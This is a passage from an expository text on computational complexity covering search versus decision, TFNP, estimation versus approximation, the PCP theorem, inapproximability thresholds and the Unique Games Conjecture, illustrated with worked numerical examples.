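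Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for verifiers whose overestimates and underestimates are limited only on average, over the beginnings of answers drawn from the desired distribution. Most good answers then appear with a probability that is too low by at most a factor proportional to H. Someone who can score complete answers can make up for this by drawing more of them and keeping the best. But the bound on the number of steps is much worse, at about H⁵ times other factors, or at least 10¹⁰ for 100 tokens.

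A small average error over the language model's own outputs is not enough. Suppose every good answer starts with 50 zeros, and the desired distribution gives one of them half the probability. If the model picks bits at random, its output starts with 50 zeros only about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. A verifier can therefore miss that answer and still have a negligible average error over the model's outputs. An algorithm guided only by the verifier's scores could then find the answer only by luck.

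Developers usually train verifiers by generating answers with the language model and minimizing the squared difference between score and result. This keeps the average difference small on the model's own outputs, but it does not rule out either failure. If the difference for every partial answer is at most ε times the model's overall success rate on the question, adding this upper bound to every score restores the weaker guarantee and removes the false zeros. But this requires knowing the success rate, and the permitted difference shrinks with it. For a question that the model answers correctly once in a billion attempts, the scores must be accurate to within about a billionth.

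## When a good solution is known to exist but is hard to find

One can prove that 8,051 is not prime without finding a factor. By a theorem of Fermat, if p is an odd prime, dividing 2^(p − 1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^8050 by 8,051 leaves 2,274, so 8,051 is composite. The calculation takes 12 squarings and 8 doublings, and the numbers stay small because one can discard multiples of 8,051 along the way. A few composite numbers pass this test, but other polynomial-time tests are always right. A computer can therefore quickly tell whether a 600-digit number is composite, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding its factors on an ordinary computer.

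An oracle for compositeness doesn't help with factoring, because we can already test for compositeness efficiently. But an oracle that answers "does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and k?" for any k lets us find a factor by binary search. The smallest prime factor of a composite number is at most its square root, about 89.7 here, so we search the numbers from 2 to 89. We ask about k = 45 (no), 67 (no), 78 (no), 84 (yes), 81 (no), 83 (yes) and 82 (no). These answers leave only 83, and 8,051 = 83 × 97. For a 600-digit number, about 1,000 questions are enough.

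Whether factoring has a search-to-decision reduction depends on which decision problem is used. Theorists who say it probably has none mean that factoring probably doesn't reduce to deciding whether a number is composite. Factoring does reduce to deciding whether a number has a factor greater than 1 and at most k, but that problem is as hard as factoring itself, because a fast way to solve it would give a fast way to factor.

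### Problems that always have a solution

Asking whether a solution exists is useless when the answer is always yes, as it is for Nash equilibria in game theory. Suppose a striker shoots left or right and a goalkeeper dives left or right. The striker always scores if the goalkeeper picks the wrong side. If the goalkeeper picks the right side, he stops every shot to the left but only half of those to the right. If both choose left with probability 1/3, the striker scores two thirds of the time. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can do better by changing only his own probabilities. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and moves has such an equilibrium.

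In this game one player's gain is the other's loss, and polynomial-time algorithms can find an equilibrium in such games. No such algorithm is known for two-player games in general. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng showed in 2006 that finding an equilibrium in the general case is as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class of problems whose solutions are certain to exist.

PPAD is part of a larger class, TFNP (total function NP), the search problems where every instance has a solution that can be checked in polynomial time. Factoring belongs to TFNP if "prime" counts as the correct answer for a prime number. *The Relative Complexity of NP Search Problems* (Beame, Cook and colleagues, 1995) gives further examples, such as finding two different subsets of a list of numbers whose products leave the same remainder when divided by a prime p. For p = 11 and the list 2, 3, 5, 7, there are 16 subsets but only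 ten possible remainders, so at least two subsets must share a remainder, as 2 × 5 and 3 × 7 do by both leaving 10. With a long list and a large p, the same counting argument still proves that a solution exists, but it gives no fast way to find one.

A more specific question about a game is whether it has an equilibrium in which the first player gets at least v points. The answer can now be no, so it is informative. But Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that this question is NP-complete. An oracle for it could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP, which is probably far more power than finding an equilibrium requires.

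Problems in TFNP are probably not NP-hard. Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou proved that if any of them were, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. This would mean NP = coNP, which few experts believe. To see why, suppose an efficient procedure could decide SAT by querying an oracle that returns equilibria of games. For an unsatisfiable formula, the list of games queried, with an equilibrium for each, would be a short proof. Anyone could check the equilibria and rerun the procedure to confirm that it answers "no".

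For equilibria, then, one of these questions is too easy to be useful and the other is probably harder than the search. Factoring has a decision problem of exactly the same difficulty, but other total problems may not. Beame and colleagues showed that when every computer has access to a certain kind of oracle, PPAD and several similar classes each contain a standard search problem that is not equivalent to any decision problem. Like other results of this kind, this does not settle what is true without the oracle.

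### Building solutions from smaller instances

The SAT procedure queries its oracle on shorter and shorter formulas. A similar approach might work for a total problem, given an oracle that solves all smaller instances. A problem is downward self-reducible if a polynomial-time procedure can solve any instance with such an oracle. Harsha, Mitropolsky and Rosen (2022) proved in *Downward Self-Reducibility in TFNP* that every TFNP problem with this property belongs to PLS, the class of problems that reduce to finding a local optimum.

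We can run the procedure without the oracle by recursively solving the smaller instances it would have queried. This can take exponentially many steps, but at any moment the memory needs to hold only one unfinished instance of each size and the solutions found so far for its subproblems. A local search can therefore step through the successive memory states, as in the PSPACE-hardness proof for forecasting local search, and stop when it has solved the original instance.

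A local search may also consider memory contents that the calculation would never produce. For the construction to work, any local optimum among these must also be a correct solution. This holds if every solution in memory is correct, which is quick to check for a problem in TFNP. The same construction fails for SAT because the memory would contain claims that some shorter formula is unsatisfiable, and nobody knows how to check those quickly. Decision problems with this kind of self-reduction can be much harder, and some are PSPACE-complete.

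In *Downward self-reducibility in the total function polynomial hierarchy*, Gajulapalli, Ghentiyala and colleagues (2025) extended the theorem to randomized procedures and to recursions that reduce some measure other than the length of the instance. They also applied it to formulas known to be satisfiable. Suppose an oracle gives a satisfying assignment for any shorter satisfiable formula, but a procedure may query it only about satisfiable formulas. Unless NP = coNP, no polynomial-time procedure can use this oracle to find a satisfying assignment for every longer satisfiable formula. The usual SAT procedure avoids this obstacle because it can query a formula that turns out to be unsatisfiable and use the answer "no".

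Harsha and colleagues obtained a stronger result for problems with unique solutions, which applies to factoring because each number has only one complete list of prime factors. If one could factor any number by factoring numbers with fewer digits, factoring would belong to UEOPL, one of the smallest known classes of total problems. Nobody knows whether factoring belongs even to PPAD, which contains UEOPL. Harsha and colleagues interpret this as evidence that knowing the factors of all smaller numbers does not make a number easy to factor. The binary search for 83 is unaffected because all its questions are about 8,051 itself.

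Gajulapalli and colleagues showed that some problems in PLS are not downward self-reducible unless every problem in PLS has a polynomial-time algorithm. Their proof uses padding, which makes an instance longer by adding meaningless symbols. They start with a problem that is as hard as any in PLS and pad its instances so that only those of length 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on have any content, each length being the square of the one before. If the padded problem were downward self-reducible, a procedure for an instance of length n could get help only from instances of length √n or less. If it asked at most n^c questions, each of those would lead to at most n^(c/2) more, then n^(c/4), and so on. The deepest level would have at most n^(2c) questions in total, so one could solve the problem, and therefore every problem in PLS, in polynomial time without an oracle.

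The same argument shows that if every NP-complete problem is downward self-reducible, then P = NP. This is compatible with every NP-complete problem having a search-to-decision reduction, because such a reduction may query instances as long as the original or longer.

### A problem in NP with no search-to-decision reduction

Padding can also produce a problem with no search-to-decision reduction. Compositeness does not quite qualify, because a factor is only one kind of witness. The remainder of 2,274, which is easy to find, also proves that 8,051 is composite. In *The Complexity of Decision versus Search*, Bellare and Goldwasser (1994) therefore say that search reduces to decision if it does so for at least one choice of witnesses. By this standard compositeness has a reduction, since the person checking can ignore the witness and run a primality test. Any question whose answer is always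 yes has one too.

Even so, they proved that some problem in NP has no such reduction, assuming that the classes EE and NEE differ, as P and NP are believed to. EE contains the decision problems that a computer can solve in double-exponential time, which means at most 2^(c × 2ⁿ) steps for some constant c. With c = 1 and n = 10, that is about 10³⁰⁸ steps. NEE contains the decision problems whose yes answers have witnesses that a computer can check in double-exponential time.

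Bellare and Goldwasser start with a problem that is in NEE but not in EE. They pad each k-bit instance with zeros to length N = 2^(2ᵏ), so a three-bit instance grows to 256 bits and a four-bit instance to 65,536. The time allowed for checking a witness, 2^(c × 2ᵏ), equals Nᶜ, which is polynomial in the new length, so the padded problem is in NP. It is not in P, because a polynomial-time algorithm for it would solve the original problem in double-exponential time.

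With padding, the answer can be yes only for strings whose length is 2^(2ᵏ) for some k and whose bits after the first k are all zero. Only 31 strings of up to 65,536 bits meet both conditions. In general, fewer than 2 log₂ N strings of at most N bits do.

Suppose that a polynomial-time procedure could find witnesses for the padded problem by querying a decision oracle. Someone without the oracle could run the procedure by trying all possible combinations of answers and checking the results, as in Krentel's theorem about SAT. That theorem allowed only a few queries. Here the procedure can make any number of queries, but the answer is always "no" for strings that do not qualify. For the other strings, there are fewer than N² combinations of answers to try, where N is the length of the longest query that the procedure has time to write. Trying them all would solve the padded problem in polynomial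 time, which is impossible if EE and NEE differ.

This argument does not apply to NP-complete problems because they have enough instances to encode every question about how a witness begins. Their search-to-decision reductions need only the answers to those questions. The padded problem has too few instances for this, so it is not NP-complete, although it is not in P either.

The assumption that EE and NEE differ implies P ≠ NP. Bellare and Goldwasser left open whether P ≠ NP alone is enough for their result. At about the same time, Russell Impagliazzo and Madhu Sudan reached the same conclusion from a different assumption, about witnesses for "no" answers in single-exponential time. Neither assumption was known to imply the other.

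The padded problem is artificial, and a more natural candidate comes from number theory. A number is a square modulo 8,051 if it is the remainder of some square. For example, 49 is one, because 7² = 49 and 90² = 8,100 = 8,051 + 49. These two square roots also reveal the factors of 8,051:

90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) = 83 × 97.

Anyone with a fast program for finding square roots modulo N could use it to factor N, provided N is odd and has at least two different prime factors. They would square a random number r modulo N and give the program only the result. Because the result doesn't show which root they started from, at least half the time the program returns a root other than r and N − r, which gives them a factor. Finding roots is therefore as hard as factoring. But nobody knows how to factor N using only an oracle that reports whether a number is a square modulo N.

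Bellare and Goldwasser also asked whether someone who can always answer yes-or-no questions correctly can at least convince others when the answer is "yes". Their theorem shows that she may not be able to find a witness to show them. Under a slightly stronger assumption, there are problems in NP for which she could not convince a sceptic even in a long conversation in which the sceptic asks random questions.

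### Estimates without solutions: the Santa Claus problem

Estimating the best achievable score can also be easier than finding a solution that comes close to it. *On Estimation Algorithms vs Approximation Algorithms* (Feige, 2008) distinguishes algorithms for these two tasks. An estimation algorithm with ratio ρ returns a number between ρ times the optimal value and the optimal value. An approximation algorithm with ratio ρ returns a solution whose score is in that range, so it can also serve as an estimation algorithm. An estimation algorithm may not provide a way to find such a solution if its estimate relies on a proof that a good solution exists but the proof gives no efficient way to construct it.

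The main example is the Santa Claus problem. Each gift has a fixed value but only some children want it, and the aim is to distribute the gifts so that the child who gets the least value gets as much as possible. For example, there might be two large gifts worth 2 each and four small gifts worth 1 each.

| Child | Large gift wanted | Small gifts wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | bicycle | book, ball |
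| Ben | bicycle | kite, drum |
| Cem | telescope | book, kite |
| Dora | telescope | ball, drum |

The gifts are worth 8 in total, so no distribution gives all four children more than 2. To give everyone exactly 2, either Ann or Ben would have to go without the bicycle and get both small gifts on their list. Likewise, either Cem or Dora would have to go without the telescope and get both small gifts on theirs. But Ann and Ben each have one small gift in common with Cem and one with Dora, so the two children who went without a large gift would both need the same small one. The best possible result for the worst-off child is therefore 1.

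Computing this value is NP-hard in general, but a relaxed version in which Santa Claus may divide the gifts is easier. For a target T, he may give each child shares of several bundles, as long as each bundle is worth at least T to that child, the child's shares add up to one, and he hands out no more than one of each gift. In the example, every child could get half of a bundle containing the large gift and half of a bundle containing both small ones, which meets the target T = 2. Nikhil Bansal and Maxim Sviridenko called this relaxed version the configuration linear program and showed that one can compute its highest achievable target, T*, in polynomial time to any desired precision.

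T* is never less than the true optimum, because any distribution of whole gifts also satisfies the relaxed rules. Feige proved in *On Allocations that Maximize Fairness* that T* exceeds the optimum by at most a constant factor, regardless of the number of children, so T* estimates the optimum to within that factor. He did not give an efficient way to find a distribution whose value is within that factor of T*.

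His proof repeatedly simplifies the problem by making random choices and uses the Lovász local lemma to show that some choice works. The lemma states that if each of many possible failures is unlikely enough and depends on only a few others, then the probability that none of them happens is positive. This probability can be tiny. For a million independent failures with a probability of 1% each, it is about 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵, so someone who makes random choices until one works would wait practically forever.

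Bernhard Haeupler, Barna Saha and Aravind Srinivasan later turned Feige's proof into a polynomial-time algorithm. By then, Arash Asadpour, Feige and Amin Saberi had found another existence proof, with a factor of 4, but it too lacked a polynomial-time algorithm. Algorithms that find the distribution in polynomial time came within a factor of 12.33, then 6, and finally 4. New existence proofs lowered the factor for estimates to 3.833, then 3.808, and then 3.534.

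The best factor for estimates is now 3.4, which Boehmer and Huang (2026) prove in *Integrality Gap of 3.4 for Santa Claus*. They list every bundle that would satisfy each child and connect two bundles for different children if they share a gift. A theorem from topology then guarantees that one can choose a bundle for each child so that no two are connected, but it gives no polynomial-time algorithm for choosing them. For the four children above, T* = 2, so the optimum is between 2/3.4, or about 0.59, and 2.

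We can thus estimate the optimum within a factor of 3.4, but the best known algorithm for finding a distribution guarantees only a factor of 4. This gap may just reflect what people have discovered so far, since nothing rules out an algorithm that finds distributions within a factor of 2. Ivona Bezáková and Varsha Dani proved that getting within any factor below 2 is NP-hard, for estimates as well as for distributions. The configuration linear program cannot guarantee a factor below 2 either, since T* is twice the optimum in the example of the four children.

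### A proven gap between estimating and finding

In *Separation between Estimation and Approximation*, Feige and Jozeph (2014) constructed problems where a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the optimal value to within a certain ratio, but none can find a solution within that ratio. They built these problems by combining MAX-3SAT with a TFNP problem that has no polynomial-time algorithm, so the result assumes that at least one such TFNP problem exists.

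Suppose an instance consists of a 600-digit composite number and a formula with 1,000 clauses, each containing three different variables. A solution consists of a proposed factor of the number and an assignment for the formula. Its score is the number of clauses the assignment satisfies, doubled if the proposed factor is correct.

A random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so some assignment satisfies at least 875 clauses. A correct factor also exists, so the best score is between 1,750 and 2,000. An algorithm that always reports 1,750, without reading the clauses, therefore has an estimation ratio of 7/8.

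Finding a good solution is harder. A polynomial-time algorithm can find an assignment that satisfies 875 clauses, but without the factor it scores only 875. The best score may be 2,000, so the algorithm guarantees a ratio of only 7/16. To guarantee more, an algorithm would have to find factors or satisfy more than 7/8 as many clauses as the best assignment does. Johan Håstad proved that satisfying that many clauses is NP-hard, so an algorithm that did so could also be used to factor. Any other problem in TFNP can replace factoring, and by weighting the two parts differently, Feige and Jozeph obtained every possible pair of ratios in which estimation is better than approximation.

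The estimate of 1,750 is easy only because the predictor doesn't have to handle restricted instances. Suppose it also accepted instances that fix the first few digits of the proposed factor. If some correct factor begins with those digits, the best score is at least 1,750, and otherwise it is at most 1,000. A predictor with a ratio of 7/8 would output at least 1,531 in the first case and at most 1,000 in the second. One could then use it to find a factor digit by digit, so such a predictor would be as hard to build as a factoring program.

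Feige and Jozeph show that a weaker assumption, such as P ≠ NP, can be enough for the separation only if it implies theirs, which is that some problem in TFNP has no polynomial-time algorithm. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm estimates the optimum within a ratio ρ and never exceeds it. Some solution then scores at least as much as the estimate, and anyone can check a proposed solution by computing its score. Finding such a solution is therefore a total search problem, and any solution that meets the estimate is within the ratio ρ. If every problem in TFNP had a polynomial-time algorithm, every such estimation algorithm would yield an equally good approximation algorithm.

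For this argument, the target has to be the estimate itself. A target of at least ρ times the optimum would not work, because someone who doesn't know the optimum may be unable to tell whether a solution qualifies. In the Santa Claus problem, the task is to find a distribution that gives every child at least T*/3.4. If all TFNP problems were easy, this one would be too.

The separation has a consequence for linear programming, one of the most common ways to design approximation algorithms. One writes a problem as an integer program, in which every variable must be 0 or 1, then allows fractions in between to get a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. The last step is to round the fractions to 0 or 1 without making the solution too much worse. The integrality gap is the worst-case ratio between the optimal values of the integer program and the linear program, and rounding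 has matched it so often that one might expect this always to be possible.

Feige and Jozeph proved that on their assumption it is not. In their most extreme example, the linear program gives exactly the right value for every instance but no help in finding a solution. They begin with a circuit that checks solutions to a problem in TFNP and outputs 1 if the solution is correct. The circuit consists of NAND gates, which output 0 if both inputs are 1 and output 1 otherwise. The variable μ stands for the circuit's output, and the aim is to maximize it. For every gate with inputs z₁ and z₂ and output z₃, there are two conditions:

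z₁ + z₂ + z₃ ≤ 2μ and z₁ + z₂ + 2z₃ ≥ 2μ.

If all variables are 0 or 1 and μ = 1, these conditions force every gate to compute its output correctly. For instance, if both inputs are 1, the first condition requires z₃ to be 0. An integer solution with μ = 1 therefore contains a solution to the original problem. Such an integer solution always exists because the problem is in TFNP, so the optimal value is always 1.

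If fractions are allowed, μ can be 1 and every other variable 1/2. For a gate inside the circuit, the left-hand sides are then 1.5 and 2, so both conditions hold. The linear program therefore also has the value 1, but this fractional solution is the same for every instance of a given size and contains no information about the correct solution. The only integer solution that is easy to find sets every variable to 0 and has the value 0. Finding a better one is as hard as solving the original problem.

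Feige and Jozeph's examples are artificial, and they note that the best known ratio is better for estimation than for approximation in only a few optimization problems. Since Feige's 2008 survey, algorithmic versions of the local lemma and other existence proofs have narrowed some of these gaps. MAX-3SAT has no such gap, apart from lower-order terms. A polynomial-time algorithm can find an assignment that satisfies at least 7/8 as many clauses as the best one, and estimating the maximum more closely than that is NP-hard.

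## When a rough estimate is as hard as an exact answer

The salesman's searches depended on exact lengths, but some questions have possible answers so far apart that even a very poor estimate is enough. Suppose only some pairs of twenty cities have a road between them, and he wants to know whether any round tour uses only existing roads, which is an NP-complete question. He draws a map on which every existing road is 1 km long and every missing road is 1,000 km long. If the tour he wants exists, the shortest tour is 20 km. Otherwise every tour uses at least one missing road, so the shortest is at least 1,019 km. He can therefore find the answer with a predictor whose estimates are up to seven times too high or too low, because it reports at most 140 km in the first case and at least 145 km in the second.

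In a gap problem, the predictor has to tell instances with a low optimal value from instances with a high one, and no instances fall in between. If an efficient translation sends every yes instance of an NP-complete problem to one side of the gap and every no instance to the other, then any estimate good enough to tell the two sides apart is NP-hard to compute.

The salesman can make the missing roads as long as he likes, so for arbitrary distances this argument applies to any fixed error factor. But his map is unrealistic, because a direct road can be far longer than a detour. The metric travelling salesman problem rules this out. He could still meet its condition by making the missing roads 2 km long, but the shortest tour would then be 20 km if it can avoid those roads and at least 21 km if it can't. With 1,000 cities, the lengths are 1,000 km and at least 1,001 km, so an error of 0.1%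 can hide the difference. MAX-3SAT has the same difficulty, since an unsatisfiable formula with 1,000 clauses may have an assignment that satisfies 999 of them.

### Creating a gap with random checks

The PCP theorem, which Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and four others proved in 1992, overcomes this difficulty. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm that turns any 3SAT formula into a new one. If the original formula is satisfiable, so is the new one. If the original is unsatisfiable, every assignment violates at least a fraction ρ of the new clauses, where ρ is a positive constant that does not depend on the formula's length.

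PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proof", a proof that someone can check by reading only a few of its bits at random places. Such proofs lead to a gap as follows:

1. A checker flips some coins, which determine the three bits of the proof to read. She accepts or rejects the proof on the basis of those three bits.
2. If the original formula is satisfiable, some proof passes whatever the coins show. If it is unsatisfiable, every proof fails for at least, say, a quarter of the possible coin flips.
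3. Now let each bit of the proof be a variable. For each possible result of the coin flips, write one clause to exclude each combination of the three bits that the checker would reject. This takes at most eight clauses.
4. If the original formula is satisfiable, a proof that always passes satisfies all the clauses. Otherwise, whatever the values of the variables, a quarter of the checks fail, and each failed check violates a clause. So at least 1/32 of the clauses are violated.

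The new formula has polynomial length because the number of coin flips grows only with log n. The quarter is just an example, and the share in the original proof was tiny.

Three bits can be enough because the proof is written so that any error affects a large part of it. A plain list of the variables' values would not work, because a random check would usually miss a single violated clause among thousands. One way to spread errors is to record, for every set of variables, whether the number of true variables in the set is odd. With three variables there are eight sets, and changing the value of one variable changes four entries, since each variable belongs to four sets.

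The checker can test whether a table has this form by picking two sets at random and checking that their entries add up, modulo 2, to the entry for the variables in exactly one of the sets. A table that differs in many places from every correct table often fails this test. To test the formula, she writes its clauses as equations and adds up a random selection of them. If even one equation is false, the total is wrong half the time. She also needs a table for products of variables. Such tables are exponentially long, so the proof of the PCP theorem combines them with more compact codes based on polynomials.

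Irit Dinur found a different proof in 2007. It starts from the small gap that already exists because every assignment to an unsatisfiable formula with m clauses violates at least 1/m of them. Each round replaces the conditions with new ones that combine several old ones, so a new condition fails if any of its parts fails. This roughly doubles the share of violated conditions and enlarges the instance by a constant factor. After about log₂ m rounds, the share has reached a constant and the size is still polynomial.

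With such a translation, a rough estimator can replace the SAT oracle in a search. To find a satisfying assignment for a formula with 300 variables, the search still fixes one variable at a time, but it translates each restricted formula and estimates the new formula's best score. That estimate shows whether the restricted formula is satisfiable, and 301 estimates are enough. When the search used approximate scores directly, errors of one clause could lead it to an assignment that failed half of the clauses. The translation prevents this by enlarging the difference between a right and a wrong choice before the score is estimated. The same estimator would also give the exact length of the shortest tour, because questions such as "is there a tour of at most 125 km?" can be translated into formulas with a gap.

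### Håstad's theorem

The PCP theorem leaves open how large the gap can be. Johan Håstad settled this for MAX-3SAT by proving that, for every ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies more than a 7/8 + ε fraction of the clauses. This holds even if every clause contains three different variables, in which case a random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average.

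For a formula with 1,000 clauses and ε = 0.001, the two cases are best scores of 1,000 and of at most 876. A predictor that is always within 61 clauses of the best score reports at least 939 in the first case and at most 937 in the second, so it tells them apart. But the best score is always between 875 and 1,000, so a fixed guess of 937.5, made without reading the formula, is never off by more than 62.5. Reducing this worst-case error by 1.5 clauses, to 61, is NP-hard.

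These numbers only illustrate the result, which concerns formulas of growing length. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time predictor keeps its error below 6.1% of the clauses on formulas of every length.

Håstad obtained the number 7/8 from a problem about equations. Each equation has three variables and requires either an odd or an even number of them to be true. Four of the eight combinations of values break the equation, so four clauses can replace it, each excluding one of those combinations. If the equation holds, all four clauses are satisfied, and if it fails, exactly three are. So when half of the equations hold, 7/8 of the clauses are satisfied. Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to tell systems in which nearly all equations can hold at once from systems in which barely more than half can.

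It is easy to determine whether all the equations can hold at once by using elimination, as in school algebra, but even a rough estimate of the largest number that can hold together is NP-hard. Because the exact question is easy, the translation through equations yields formulas that are almost, but not fully, satisfiable, and Håstad needed a separate argument for satisfiable ones.

Feige's survey *Approximation Thresholds for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* found the same pattern in many other problems. For a suitable version of each, the best possible estimate uses only simple quantities such as the number of clauses. For example, suppose every item belongs to exactly four sets, and we must choose half of the sets to cover as many items as possible. A random half misses any given item with probability about 1/16, so we can always cover at least 15/16 of the items, and guaranteeing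 a better ratio is NP-hard.

Feige also states that the hardness results in his survey apply to estimating the optimal value as well as to finding a solution. After translating a formula into an optimization problem, one can decide whether the formula is satisfiable by comparing the estimate with a threshold, without looking at an assignment. To separate estimating from finding, Feige and Jozeph therefore needed problems whose solutions are guaranteed to exist.

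### The thresholds for some well-known problems

The set cover problem is to choose the fewest of the given sets that together contain all n items. MAX-CUT is the problem of splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them, where all links here have equal weight. The ratios below are shares of the optimum for maximization problems and multiples of it for minimization problems. The exception is clique, where the entries give the factor by which the largest clique may exceed the one found.

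| Problem | Best polynomial-time guarantee | No better guarantee than | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAX-3SAT | 7/8 | 7/8 | P ≠ NP |
| Clique, n people | about n/(log n)³ | n^(1−ε), for every ε > 0 | P ≠ NP |
| Set cover, n items | about ln n | about ln n | P ≠ NP |
| MAX-CUT | 0.878 | 16/17, or 0.941 | P ≠ NP |
| MAX-CUT | 0.878 | 0.878 | P ≠ NP and the Unique Games Conjecture |
| Metric travelling salesman | slightly below 3/2 | 111/110 | P ≠ NP |

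When Feige wrote his survey, the limits for clique and set cover were already known, but their proofs relied on stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP. David Zuckerman removed the extra assumption for clique in 2006, and Dinur and David Steurer did so for set cover in 2014.

Clique is so hard to estimate because any gap can be enlarged. We first turn a formula into a network by creating a "person" for each of the seven ways to satisfy each clause. Two people know each other if they stand for different clauses and don't assign conflicting values to any variable. The size of the largest clique is then the largest number of clauses that one assignment can satisfy. For the formulas above, that number is either 1,000 or at most 876.

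Next, one builds a larger network from all pairs of people. Two pairs know each other if their first members are the same or know each other, and likewise for their second members. The size of the largest clique in the new network is exactly the square of its size in the old one. The smaller value was at most 87.6% of the larger one, and it is at most 76.7% after one squaring and 35% after three. By repeating this, one can turn an estimator with any constant error factor into one with a factor as close to 1 as desired. However, three squarings enlarge the network from 7,000 members to about 6 × 10³⁰.

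For the metric travelling salesman problem, Nicos Christofides found an algorithm with ratio 3/2 in 1976. Nobody improved on that ratio until 2021, when Karlin, Klein and Oveis Gharan lowered it by a little over 10⁻³⁶. *Approximating the Rural Postman Problem below 3/2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites two later papers with further improvements. Achieving a ratio close enough to 1 is NP-hard. The survey *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems* gives 220/219 as the ratio below which this hardness is proven. Later work raised it to 117/116, and *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025) reached 111/110 with the help of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to improve programs.

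If P ≠ NP, the limit of 111/110 rules out a polynomial-time predictor that is always within 0.45% of the shortest length. The best proven estimate comes from a linear program. If its value is L, the shortest tour is between L and 1.5L, so a prediction of 1.2L is never off by more than 20%. Nobody knows how hard it is to guarantee an error between these two figures, such as 5%. According to a long-standing conjecture, the shortest tour is at most 4/3 of L. A proof would bring the guaranteed error down to about 14%, even if it gave no method for finding such a tour.

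Other NP-hard problems have no threshold. In the knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the task is to choose the most valuable selection within a weight limit. Suppose there are 100 items with thirty-digit values, and each fits on its own. We round every value down to a multiple of 1/10,000 of the largest value. Across 100 items, this loses at most 100/10,000, or 1%, of the largest value. The best selection is worth at least as much as the most valuable item, so the loss is at most 1% of the optimum.

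The rounded values are whole numbers of at most 10,000 units, so no selection is worth more than a million units. A program can add one item at a time and record the lightest selection that reaches each possible total. This takes about 100 million steps and produces a selection as well as an estimate. For n items and a permitted error ε, it takes about n³/ε steps, so knapsack cannot have a gap like MAX-3SAT's unless P = NP. The exact optimum is NP-hard to compute only because the values can have many digits, and a translation from SAT to knapsack puts the answer in the last of them.

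### The Unique Games Conjecture

The best algorithm for MAX-CUT, which Michel Goemans and David Williamson published in 1995, replaces the two groups with directions in space. It gives each point of the network an arrow of length 1 and scores each link (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between the arrows at its two ends. Opposite arrows score 1 and identical arrows score 0, so every division into two groups is a special case in which all arrows point in one of two opposite directions. Semidefinite programming finds the arrows with the highest total score in polynomial time.

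For a ring of five points, the best division cuts four of the five links. Representing the points as arrows gives a higher total, since neighbours can all be 144° apart, which scores 0.905 per link and 4.52 in total. Splitting the space in half at random through the centre divides the arrows into two groups. Arrows 144° apart land on opposite sides with probability 144/180, or 80%, so this cuts four links on average. The ratio of a link's probability of being cut to its score is never below 0.878, which occurs at about 134°, where the probability is 0.742 and the score is 0.845. The total score V is therefore an estimate of the best division, which always cuts between 0.878V and V links.

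Whether a cleverer method can do better depends on the unique games problem. Every point of a network gets one of k colours, and each link has a rule that pairs each colour at one end with exactly one at the other. The aim is to satisfy as many links as possible. If all of them can be satisfied, a solution is easy to find in a connected network, because one point's colour determines all the others, so there are only k choices to try. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that the problem becomes very hard as soon as a few links have to fail. More precisely, he conjectured that for every δ > 0 there is a number of colours for which it is NP-hard to tell games in which a share 1 − δ of the links can be satisfied from games in which at most a share δ can. With δ = 1%, the task is to tell games in which 99% of the links can be satisfied from games in which at most 1% can.

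*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that beating an approximation ratio of 0.878 for MAX-CUT is as hard as refuting the Unique Games Conjecture. It also mentions a subexponential-time algorithm that distinguishes the two kinds of games in the conjecture, though no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

In 2008, Prasad Raghavendra generalized the MAX-CUT result to constraint satisfaction problems. In these problems, each variable has a fixed number of possible values, and each condition is of a permitted kind and involves only a few variables. MAX-3SAT, MAX-CUT and unique games are examples. Raghavendra proved that if the unique games conjecture is true, then for every such problem a single type of semidefinite program gives the best ratio that any polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee, up to an arbitrarily small error.

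Raghavendra's proof starts with an instance, like the ring of five points, on which the program's value is well above the true optimum. It uses this instance as a building block to translate unique games into new instances with nearly the same gap, so closing that gap would be NP-hard. Raghavendra also showed how to turn the program's result into a solution that is almost as good as the ratio allows. Estimating and finding therefore have the same threshold, and a polynomial-time predictor that only estimates values does no better in the worst case than an algorithm that finds solutions. Feige and Jozeph's examples don't contradict this, because they allow only special combinations of conditions, while Raghavendra's theorem covers problems in which the permitted kinds of conditions can be combined freely.

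In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, including a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a Lean formalization. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) describes the proof's main device and reports that none of the manuscripts had been peer reviewed, but Xie did not compile the Lean files. Another paper from the same month, *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026), still states unique games hardness as a conjecture. If the proof is correct, the 0.878 limit for MAX-CUT and Raghavendra's theorem depend only on P ≠ NP.

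### How much time a rough estimate takes

An NP-hardness result shows that rough estimates take more than polynomial time if P ≠ NP, but not how much more. Suppose that solving a formula of length n takes 2ⁿ steps and that the translation produces a formula of length N = n³. We can then conclude only that a rough estimate for a formula of length N takes at least about 2^(N^(1/3)) steps. For N = 1,000, that is 2¹⁰, or about a thousand steps, while an exact answer takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰. To show that rough estimates are nearly as slow as exact answers, we need a translation that barely lengthens the formula.

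Dinur's method can produce formulas that are longer than the original by a factor of only a power of log n, but their gap is small. The usual way to widen a gap is parallel repetition, in which the checker asks t questions at once and accepts only if all the answers are right. The probability that a false proof passes then shrinks exponentially in t. But n possible questions become nᵗ possible combinations, so three repetitions turn a thousand questions into a billion.

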